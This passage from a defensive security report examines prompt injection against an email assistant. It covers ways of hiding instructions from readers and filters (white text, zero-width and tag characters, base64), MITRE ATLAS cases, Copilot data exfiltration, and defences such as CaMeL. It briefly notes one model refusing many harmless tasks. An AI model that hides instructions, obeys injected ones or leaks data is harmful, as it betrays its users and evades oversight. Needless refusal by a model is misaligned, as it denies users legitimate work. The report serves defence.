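An injection that works in the vendor's tests can still fail in use. The furniture maker's employee may notice a strange instruction in the supplier's email and delete it, or a filter may block the email before it reaches the model. Attackers use prompt obfuscation to avoid both.

Obfuscation is possible because the employee, the filter and the model each receive a different version of the email. The employee sees a rendered message with fonts, colours and pictures. The filter usually gets a plain string that the vendor's code has extracted from the email, and the model gets token ids. The model has to read an instruction to follow it, so the attacker needs text that the model can read but that the employee or the filter misses.

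### What each kind of hiding requires

The table adds invisible Unicode characters to the ways of hiding prompts listed in MITRE's *LLM Prompt Obfuscation*, because MITRE ATLAS classifies a case that used them under the same technique.

| Class | Examples | Reader it should escape | What the attacker needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual hiding | Tiny text, text in the background colour, hidden HTML elements | The person | Whether the application keeps the text and discards its formatting |
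| Invisible Unicode | Zero-width characters, tag characters | The person, and filters that search for words | Whether the characters survive text cleaning, and whether the model can decode them |
| Encoding | Base64 (data rewritten as letters, digits and a few symbols), rot13 (each letter shifted 13 places) | The filter, and a person who sees only gibberish | Whether the model, or a tool it can call, will decode the text |
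| Metadata | Data stored inside an image file, document properties | The person | Which fields the application passes to the model |

The last column covers rendering, text cleaning and tokenization, which the system prompt seldom determines. The vendor's code controls whether white text survives the conversion from HTML to plain text, regardless of the model's instructions. A subscriber can find out by having the assistant summarise a test message in their own account. The system prompt might help a little if it lists the email fields the model receives.

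### Two kinds of character probing

So far in this report, special-character probing has meant finding out which characters mark structure, like the equals signs. To hide text, an attacker needs to find out which characters survive processing, and these may not be the same ones. A zero-width space, which is invisible on screen, may survive every processing step without marking any structure, while the cleaning code may remove a role marker even though it does mark structure. ATLAS's entry for Special Character Sets describes only probing for structure, so it isn't evidence that invisible characters reach the model.

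Whether a hidden prompt survives also has to be checked separately for each reader. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025), which uses invisible characters to mark documents, tested 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. This test covered only what a person sees. The paper kept 130 characters that left no visible trace in any of the three, and warns that some may still show up in other browsers or editors.

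The tokens a model receives depend partly on the program that serves it. Unicode often allows the same visible text to be stored in several ways. A Korean syllable, for example, can be one character or a sequence of component letters. The normalisation form NFC merges such sequences into single characters, and NFD splits those characters into sequences (*TokSuite*, 2025). According to *Inference-Engine Fingerprinting Attacks are Practical* (2026), the Qwen models specify NFC, and vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM apply it, but llama.cpp and Ollama do not. The same Korean email can therefore reach the same model as different tokens on two servers.

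NFC normalization doesn't remove zero-width spaces. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) describes an audit that placed zero-width spaces and a character that reverses text direction near chat-template boundaries. None of the byte-level tokenizers in the audit, including the paper's own, detected or removed these characters. The paper leaves detection and removal to the application.

### Whether the model can decode what it receives

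A model may receive invisible characters but fail to decode them. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) gave five models 30 trivia questions, each with an invisible instruction to answer with a different word. One version encoded each hidden letter as eight zero-width characters. The other used tag characters, which are Unicode characters that mirror the ordinary keyboard characters but that almost no font displays. Some runs included a system prompt that mentioned the hidden text or explained how to decode it, and some gave the model a tool for running Python code.

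| Model | Followed the hidden instruction, no tool (%) | With the Python tool (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7 | 51.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8 | 49.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1 | 1.6 |

These averages overstate how well the attack would work by email, because three of the four conditions behind them included a hint in the system prompt, which the sender of an email can't edit. Without a hint or a tool, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time. With the tool but no hint, compliance was between 0% and 11%. It came close to 100% only for some models that had both. The email assistant can't run code, so the 1.1% is the more relevant figure for its vendor. The hidden instruction was also harmless, and a model might be more likely to refuse a request to send out an invoice. But the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones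 may need less help with decoding.

White text has none of these problems for the attacker. Once the vendor's code has discarded the colour, the model receives ordinary words.

An attacker who hides instructions in invisible text would gain from knowing which company's model the application uses and whether it can run code. With a code-execution tool and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the instructions encoded in zero-width characters and almost none of those in tag characters, while Claude Opus 4 followed 100% of the tag-character instructions and 48% to 68% of the zero-width ones. Graves suspects that differences between the tokenizers explain this but didn't inspect them. Graves assumed an attacker who doesn't know the system prompt, and points out that one who can't identify the model could include both encodings.

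### Obfuscation in the ATLAS cases

If attackers usually needed to study an application's prompt before hiding an injection, the ATLAS case studies should show discovery steps before obfuscation steps. Five cases illustrate the range:

| Case and target | What the researchers hid, and how | What the method relied on | Earlier discovery step (AML.T0069)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS0026, Microsoft 365 Copilot | The malicious part of an email (method not recorded) | Copilot indexes email that nobody has opened | Yes, for delimiters and for function and object names |
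| CS0040, ChatGPT | A prompt in tiny, background-coloured text in a document's header | Header text reaches the model | No |
| CS0041, AI coding assistants | A prompt in invisible Unicode in a settings file | Code editors and GitHub's review page don't display the characters | No |
| CS0045, the code editor Cursor | A prompt in a web page's title tag, with a base64 command | The scraping tool returns the title | No |
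| CS0046, Claude Computer Use | A command in a PDF, encoded with base64 and rot13 | The agent can run the decoding in a shell | No |

At least three more cases (CS0059, CS0061 and CS0066) also include obfuscation without an AML.T0069 step. In CS0061, the researchers turned to encoding after a model's safeguards had blocked some of their prompts, so they learned from failed attempts. Two other cases, CS0048 and CS0051, record discovery but no obfuscation.

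Even in CS0026, MITRE ATLAS doesn't record any of the discovered strings being used to hide the email from its recipient. It does record that one of them made part of the email look like a snippet from a real document.

Eight cases are too few to establish how often attackers study a target first. Most ATLAS cases of this kind are based on researchers' own write-ups, which might leave out what the researchers learned by casual trial. Still, the missing steps are consistent with how the attack works, because someone who puts white text in a document header has no obvious use for the application's delimiters.

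### Hidden characters in Copilot, 2024

The best-known use of invisible characters mainly hid outgoing data, though it is often misremembered as a hidden prompt. In August 2024, Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, a post on a security researcher's blog, described an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot search the user's other mail and write what it found into a link, using invisible tag characters. The link looked ordinary, and clicking it sent the data to the researcher's server. The post adds that an attacker could also use the characters to hide the instructions in the email. The email included an example of the encoding for Copilot to imitate, which served much the same purpose as the hints in Graves's tests.

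The researcher first reported the problem on 17 January 2024, and Microsoft closed the report the next day as low severity. In February, the researcher showed the whole sequence extracting sales figures, and Microsoft opened an internal case. The exploit had stopped working by July. Microsoft didn't explain the fix, and Embrace The Red reports only that Copilot no longer seemed to display links. The fix may have affected only the links, so a defender shouldn't assume that Copilot now strips the characters.

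The underlying behaviour extended beyond Copilot. Since 2024, security researchers have documented several leading models following instructions in tag characters, according to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026). *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (July 2026) reported such instructions in tool descriptions, where the same text again appeared differently to the person approving a tool, a string filter and the model.

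### Comparing the three versions

The vendor can look for such differences directly, without writing an attack.

1. **Plant test words.** Write a harmless email with a different random word in each possible hiding place, and one in the ordinary text.
2. **Record all three versions.** Take a screenshot of the email as the employee sees it, and save the filter's input and the model's token ids. List invisible characters by their code numbers, because a log viewer may not display them.
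3. **Compare the raw text with a normalised copy.** *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends an alert when normalisation removes control or format characters, and a log of everything it drops or replaces.
4. **Compare the tokenizers.** If the filter is itself a model, check that it handles invisible and look-alike characters in the same way as the main model.
5. **Clean the text once, before the filter**, and give the filter and the model the same result.

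An invented set of results shows how to read the comparison:

| Test word in | Employee sees it? | Filter gets it? | Model gets it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Background-coloured text | No | Yes | Yes | Drop it, or show it to the employee |
| The email's HTML title | No | No | Yes | Drop it, or send it to the filter too |
| Tag characters | No | Only as unreadable codes | Yes, as codes | Remove them |
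| Image metadata | No | No | No | Test again if the product starts to read images |

The title is the worst result here because its text reaches the model but neither of the others. A vendor that tested only the filter would never find this problem, because the filter works correctly on everything it receives.

The comparison can't detect encoded text, because all three readers receive the same base64 string and differ only in whether they can decode it. Normalisation also leaves the string unchanged. The vendor can flag long base64 strings in email, and Graves also suggests watching for tool calls that decode Unicode. In CS0059, the researchers phrased their instructions as ordinary business text, which ATLAS counts as obfuscation and no cleaning rule will catch.

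### What cleaning costs

*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of injections in social-media pages, found that cleaning HTML and Unicode made models follow fewer injected instructions, but it warns that the application may then retrieve less of what it needs. The benchmark hides some injections in image descriptions and screen-reader labels. Deleting all such text would also remove legitimate information that some people use, even though most never see it.

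Invisible characters also have legitimate uses. *Institutional Books* (2026), a project that cleans scanned text, explains that the zero-width space marks possible line breaks in Thai, Khmer, Myanmar and Japanese. Indic scripts use zero-width joiners to control how letters combine. Many emoji use the same character to join several symbols, so removing it can split a family emoji into separate people. The flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales contain tag characters, and without them each becomes a plain black flag.

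Stronger normalisation also changes visible text. NFKC, which replaces many special forms with plain ones, turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2. In a supplier's email, "20 m²" would become "20 m2", which is still readable, but "10²" would become "102", a different number.

Tests on detectors of AI-written text give some idea of how well cleaning can undo hidden changes to text. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a three-step cleaner restored 97% of documents exactly after an attack with zero-width characters, and the rest differed only because NFKC normalization had altered characters in the originals. Look-alike letters, such as a Cyrillic "а" in an English word, were harder to undo. Unicode's full list of look-alikes reversed 98.0% of the substitutions, while a shorter, hand-picked table reversed 61.8%. But the full list also changed 15% of clean documents, compared with 3% for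 the table, and made four of the nine detectors wrongly flag more human writing as AI-written, while the table caused no such errors.

A vendor with customers in several countries can reduce the damage by using the heaviest normalisation only for comparison. *Institutional Books* does this when it checks whether two passages match, and never stores the normalised text or shows it to users. The email assistant's filter could examine both the lightly cleaned text and a heavily normalised copy, while the model receives only the lightly cleaned text.

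Rules for removal can be narrow too. In Graves's zero-width scheme, a 12-character instruction takes 96 invisible characters in a row, which no Thai or Hindi sentence would contain. A limit on run length would catch it and leave ordinary joiners alone, and a limit on the total per message would make it harder to get around the first limit by spreading the characters out. The filter could remove tag characters except where they complete a known flag emoji. The vendor should test these rules on real mail in each customer's language before enabling them, because English test messages contain almost nothing the rules could break.

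## Choosing where to interrupt the sequence

The vendor can act at three points. It can keep outsiders from learning about the assistant, watch for attempts to do so, or limit what a successful injection can do. How much effort the first deserves depends on whether a system prompt is worth keeping secret, which security practitioners disagree about.

### Whether the prompt should be a secret

According to *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, published by the software security non-profit OWASP, a system prompt is not a secret and must not serve as a security control. Passwords, keys and decisions about who may do what don't belong in it. If a leaked prompt shows that the model alone decides which customers can see which records, the flaw is leaving that decision to the model, and the leak only exposed it. According to the entry, attackers can work out many of the prompt's rules anyway by using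 the product.

Some developers behave as though they agree, including xAI, which publishes Grok's prompt.

The other side values secrecy partly for commercial reasons. *Module 7*, a training page from the application security vendor F5, compares losing a system prompt to disclosing sensitive source code. F5 gives no data to support the analogy, but Pape and colleagues also found that many owners see their prompts this way. The other side also values secrecy for the delay it may cause, since an attacker who has to guess the rules may need more attempts.

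In one part of its entry, OWASP says that internal decision rules "should be kept confidential". Its example is a bank chatbot whose prompt contains a transaction limit of $5,000 a day, and it warns that an attacker who reads the prompt could get past the limit. That follows only if the prompt alone enforces the limit. If the bank's payment system rejects anything above $5,000, knowing the limit doesn't help the attacker exceed it, and the bank could publish it in its terms and conditions.

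On security, OWASP has the better argument. The LLMail-Inject contestants broke an email assistant without seeing its prompt, and automated search quickly broke undefended models. Secrecy somewhat delays a stranger who gets only a few attempts, and the MELON test suggests that a hidden instruction can matter when a defence relies on it. Regardless of the injection risk, a company whose product is mostly prompt has a commercial reason for secrecy, because it loses something when a competitor copies the prompt. xAI's example doesn't settle the commercial question, since nobody can copy Grok by reading its prompt.

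To decide where to interrupt the sequence, the vendor can suppose that its whole prompt appears on a public website tomorrow and list what it would have to change. Anything on the list besides the prompt's wording is a secret or a control that belongs outside the prompt.

### Preventing discovery

Deleting sensitive content from the prompt is the easiest form of prevention, because nobody can extract what isn't there. Developers can store keys on the server and enforce limits in code. MITRE ATLAS also recommends restricting access to stored prompt templates, tool definitions and configuration files, which prevents attackers from reading them without querying the model.

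What remains in the prompt is harder to protect, since paraphrases can get past both secrecy instructions and output filters.

### Detecting it

In ATLAS case AML.CS0037, discovery took place where the victim could see it, in emails to a support address. Researchers found the address on a company's website and emailed it a prompt asking for a reply to a different address. From the reply, they learned that an AI agent was reading the mailbox, that incoming mail triggered it and that it could send mail. Further emails revealed a file of customer accounts and a function for fetching sales records. A final email used both, and the agent sent out the whole file and every record.

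All of this went through the company's own mailbox. An alert on replies to any address other than the sender's would have caught the first email, before the researchers knew about the file. Other signs to look for in logs are requests to list tools, bursts of odd characters, and many short conversations asking about the assistant's instructions.

Other attackers would have left less behind:

| Where the attacker learns | Who could see it |
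|---|---|
| The victim's own assistant, by email | The victim and the vendor |
| A subscription in the attacker's name | The vendor only |
| A public repository, or a program installed on the attacker's computer | Usually nobody |
| A private copy, built from a leaked prompt and an open-weight model | Nobody |

The third row is a small exception because a vendor that hosts the file itself has server logs of who downloaded it, though it is hard to infer intent from a download. In the last two rows, the attacker never sends the vendor a query, so there is nothing to log. A log with no suspicious entries is therefore weak evidence that nobody has studied the product.

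A planted string can catch some of these people later. If the vendor adds a random suffix to the name of its mail function, no honest customer will type that name. An incoming email that contains it comes from someone who has seen the prompt or the tool list, even if they read it in a public file. The method misses attackers who describe the function in ordinary words. ATLAS also suggests placing invented secrets or customer records in the data during a red-team exercise and trying to extract them. Those records could stay in place afterwards as an alarm.

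Rate limits cap the number of attempts, which affects how much it helps to keep role markers secret. The earlier success rates were 32.05% with forged role markers and 5.18% without them. If attempts are independent, an attacker who knows the markers has a 98% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and one who doesn't has a 41% chance. With 100 attempts, both chances are above 99%. Keeping the markers secret would therefore help under a ten-attempt limit but make almost no difference if attempts were unlimited. The limit has to count attempts across accounts because a patient attacker can open several.

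### Limiting what a successful injection can do

Least privilege means giving the assistant only the permissions its task requires. In ATLAS's version, an agent that acts for a user should never have permissions that the user lacks, and a tool shared between agents should take on the permissions of whichever agent calls it. This prevents the furniture maker's assistant from opening another company's mailbox, but it doesn't protect the employee's own mailbox, which the assistant has to read to do its job. The vendor needs narrower rules for that mailbox, such as letting the nightly summary read mail but not send any.

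Confirmation covers some of the rest. The email assistant's rule about asking before it sends is in the system prompt, where an injection can contradict it. The vendor's code should instead hold the message until the employee approves it, and should display the real recipient and text rather than a summary by the model, which an injection could influence. An employee who approves forty messages a day will probably stop reading them, so requests for approval should be matched to the consequences of the action, as ATLAS advises.

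A stricter option is to block automatic tool calls once untrusted text has entered the model's input. The block must stay in place when the user sends a new message, because an attacker can delay the tool call until then. In AML.CS0038, a researcher used an email to instruct Google's Gemini to wait for the user's next request before searching the user's documents. According to ATLAS, the delay was meant to get around controls on automatic tool use.

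OWASP recommends running such controls outside the model, where they behave the same way every time and can be audited. It also advises splitting work that needs different levels of access among several agents, each with only the privileges it needs. Tests of CaMeL revealed a drawback to that advice.

### CaMeL: choosing the actions before reading the email

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, prevents untrusted text from adding actions to the agent's plan. It builds on Simon Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern of 2023, which uses two models. For the question about Thursday's timber delivery, it would work like this:

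1. The planning model sees the employee's question and the tool descriptions, but no email. It writes a short program that finds the supplier's latest message, gets an answer from it and shows the answer to the employee.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the email in a variable, which the planning model never reads.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the answer.
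4. The interpreter keeps track of which values came from untrusted text. Before each tool call, it can check them against the vendor's policies.

The program contains no step that sends mail, so an email that asks for the latest invoice can't add that step, even if the attacker knows the equals signs, the role markers or the name of the mail function. The email can still make the second model give a wrong answer, for example that the delivery is confirmed when it isn't. If the employee had asked for a reply, a planted address might end up in the "to" field, a case the policies in step 4 are meant to handle.

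The design also limits which requests the system can carry out, because CaMeL can follow only the paths that the planning model wrote in advance. This is a problem when an employee writes "do what Anna asks in her last message", since the action depends on the email's contents.

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes requests to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built from three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one sent notifications, and an orchestrator gave the other two their tasks. The user asked for a summary to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The orchestrator pasted the summary, which contained an injected instruction, into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model added a step that emailed the applicants'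 data to an outsider. The fix, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

They then measured attack success and task completion on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. Each attack success rate comes from 949 cases, and each completion rate comes from 97 tasks with no attack.

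| Model | Attack success: no CaMeL (%) | CaMeL in each agent (%) | Multi-CaMeL (%) | Tasks completed: no CaMeL (%) | CaMeL in each agent (%) | Multi-CaMeL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 |
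| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 |

For GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, multi-CaMeL removed a serious risk but also reduced the number of completed tasks by more than two thirds. GPT-5.5 kept about three quarters of its completed tasks, but it had already resisted every attack without multi-CaMeL, so on this benchmark the vendor would lose 21 percentage points of task completion for no visible gain. Fable 5's rates are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps mistaking them for a security test. On the 45 tasks without refusals, multi-CaMeL lowered completion from 91.1% to 84.4%, a difference of three tasks.

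How much performance drops depends heavily on the task. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5 scored only 8 points lower under multi-CaMeL. Most failures happened because the program had to be complete before any data arrived, and the data then required a step the program didn't include. Each tool also needs a description of its output format, since the planning model must write code for output it hasn't seen.

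GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable despite its 0.0% without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the benchmark's attacks may be too weak, and they cite a large public competition in which attacks succeeded against every frontier model tested. Similarly, the fixed attacks of Nasr and colleagues failed against GPT-5 Mini, but their automated search succeeded.

Multi-CaMeL's zeros have a better basis, because the design rules out a whole kind of attack, but they have limits too. Untrusted text can still influence which of the program's existing branches runs. The interpreter can also miss a dependency, for instance when an untrusted value decides whether the program changes another variable, which then keeps its trusted label. The tests ran with no policies switched on, so they don't measure how well the policies would protect that "to" field, or how many more tasks would fail with them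 on.

Older defences can also reduce the number of tasks completed. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), an injection detector cut the share of tasks that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed under attack from 60.9% to 32.0%. Repeating the user's request raised the figure to 69.9%. Scores under attack are partly unfair to every defence because some AgentDojo injections overwrite text that the task needs, such as the bill that the user asked the agent to pay. The completion rates in the table avoid this problem because they come from runs without attacks.

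### A customer-email agent, item by item

Suppose the vendor now offers an agent that answers the furniture maker's customers by itself. It can look up orders, issue refunds of up to €100 and send replies. The table lists what an outsider could learn about the agent.

| Item an outsider could learn | Later step it serves | Control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiters around the quoted email | Crafting: ending the quotation early | A new random delimiter for each request | A look-alike may work |
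| Which model the agent uses | Crafting: forging role markers | Encoding typed markers as ordinary text | Other spellings can imitate a marker |
| That the model receives white text | Obfuscation | Cleaning the text once, before the filter | An instruction worded as ordinary business |
| Name of the refund function | Crafting: aiming at a useful action | Code that refunds only the sender's own orders | Undeserved refunds on real orders |
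| The €100 limit | Crafting: asking for just under the limit | The limit in code, with a monthly total per customer | Small frauds spread over many accounts |
| That the agent replies to any address it is given | Injection: getting data out | Code that replies only to the address on the order | Someone who controls a customer's mailbox |
| A password for the order database, left in the prompt | None; the attacker logs in directly | A new password, kept on the server | Whatever the attacker copied before the change |

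The first three controls make an injection less likely to work, but a persistent attacker can probably get past each of them. The controls on refunds and the reply address still work even if the attacker has read the entire prompt and the model follows every instruction in the email. The vendor should build these first. They are ordinary code, and the furniture maker would want most of them even if a human clerk answered the mail.

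### Halving discovery or halving injection success

Some controls only lower a probability, and a vendor that can afford only one of them has to choose. Suppose again that the attacker identifies the right role markers 80% of the time, with the same two success rates as before. The attacker has the markers for either every attempt or none, and the attempts are otherwise independent. The table gives the chance of at least one success.

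| Change | 1 attempt (%) | 10 attempts (%) | 100 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 86.6 | 99.9 |
| Halve discovery, from 80% to 40% | 15.9 | 63.9 | 99.7 |
| Halve both success rates | 13.3 | 70.7 | 98.5 |

Under the formula for the overall success rate of a single attempt, halving injection success always lowers the rate more than halving the success of the step that obtains the information. The difference is half the injection success rate without the information, or 2.6 percentage points here. If the information helped less, with injection succeeding 35% of the time with it and 30% without it, the difference would be 15 points.

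With ten attempts, the order reverses, because trying again can make up for a lower success rate but not for never having learned the markers. At 100 attempts, neither change helps much. Limiting the attacker to ten attempts instead of 100 lowers the chance of success by 13 percentage points, far more than either halving does at 100, provided that the attacker can't practise somewhere else. None of these columns applies to an action that the code refuses to carry out.

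### What ATLAS links to each stage

A team that chooses controls by looking up techniques in ATLAS will get an uneven list. This table covers mitigations M0001 to M0036 in the 2026.07 data file.

| Stage | ATLAS entry | Linked mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | AML.T0069 | Access control for stored files (M0005) and live systems (M0019); guardrails (M0020) |
| Extraction, as theft | AML.T0056 | Guardrails; guidelines for the model (M0021); model alignment (M0022); red-teaming (M0035) |
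| Prompt crafting | AML.T0065 | None |
| Prompt obfuscation | AML.T0068 | Guardrails; red-teaming |
| Prompt injection | AML.T0051 | M0019 to M0022; logging (M0024); input and output validation (M0033); red-teaming |

ATLAS lists no mitigation for prompt crafting, which makes some sense because attackers write their prompts where defenders can't reach them. But attackers also revise those prompts against the live product. ATLAS links its mitigation for query limits (M0004) to a separate entry, AML.T0042, to restrict the repeated queries that refine an attack. Teams worried about crafting can consult that entry.

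The gaps in detection are harder to explain. ATLAS links logging to injection but not to discovery or extraction, although logs can show repeated probing. It doesn't link query limits to discovery or extraction either. It links red-teaming to extraction as a form of theft but not to discovery, even though a tester would send the same requests for both.

The table omits least privilege, confirmation and the block on automatic tool calls (M0026 to M0030). ATLAS links these controls to misusing an agent's tools (AML.T0053) and getting data out through them (AML.T0086). Those links are accurate, since the controls don't stop the model from obeying an injection. But a team that looks up only AML.T0051 will miss the controls that matter most for the customer-email agent.

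### Recording a leak by what it enables

The four grades below follow OWASP's view that the risk of a leak lies in what the prompt exposes. Testers often grade by how much text came out, which can rank six thousand possibly harmless words about tone and formatting above a single line with a password, which needs an urgent response.

| Severity | What the leak enables | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
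| Critical | Access without using the model | The database password | Replace it at once and check for past use |
| High | An action that only the prompt forbids | A refund limit that no code applies | Move the rule into code |
| Medium | A measurably better injection, while other controls hold | A delimiter that raised success in the vendor's own test | Change it and test again |
| Low | Nothing that a normal user couldn't see | Instructions about tone | None for security |

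The record should list commercial loss separately, because a prompt can have commercial value even if it doesn't help an attacker. It should also state whether the tester got the exact text or a paraphrase, how many queries it took, which control would prevent the leak from causing harm, and whether other customers share the same text. For the customer-email agent, an entry might read: "The tester obtained the exact refund limit in two emails from an outside address. No code enforces the limit, and all customers share the same prompt. The finding is rated high."

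A Medium grade requires a test with and without the information, such as the four-group comparison described earlier. Until the vendor has run one, reporting "Medium, untested" is more honest than giving a number. The grade can also become outdated, because the same leaked line may enable something new if the furniture maker raises the refund limit to €5,000 or the vendor gives the agent another tool.
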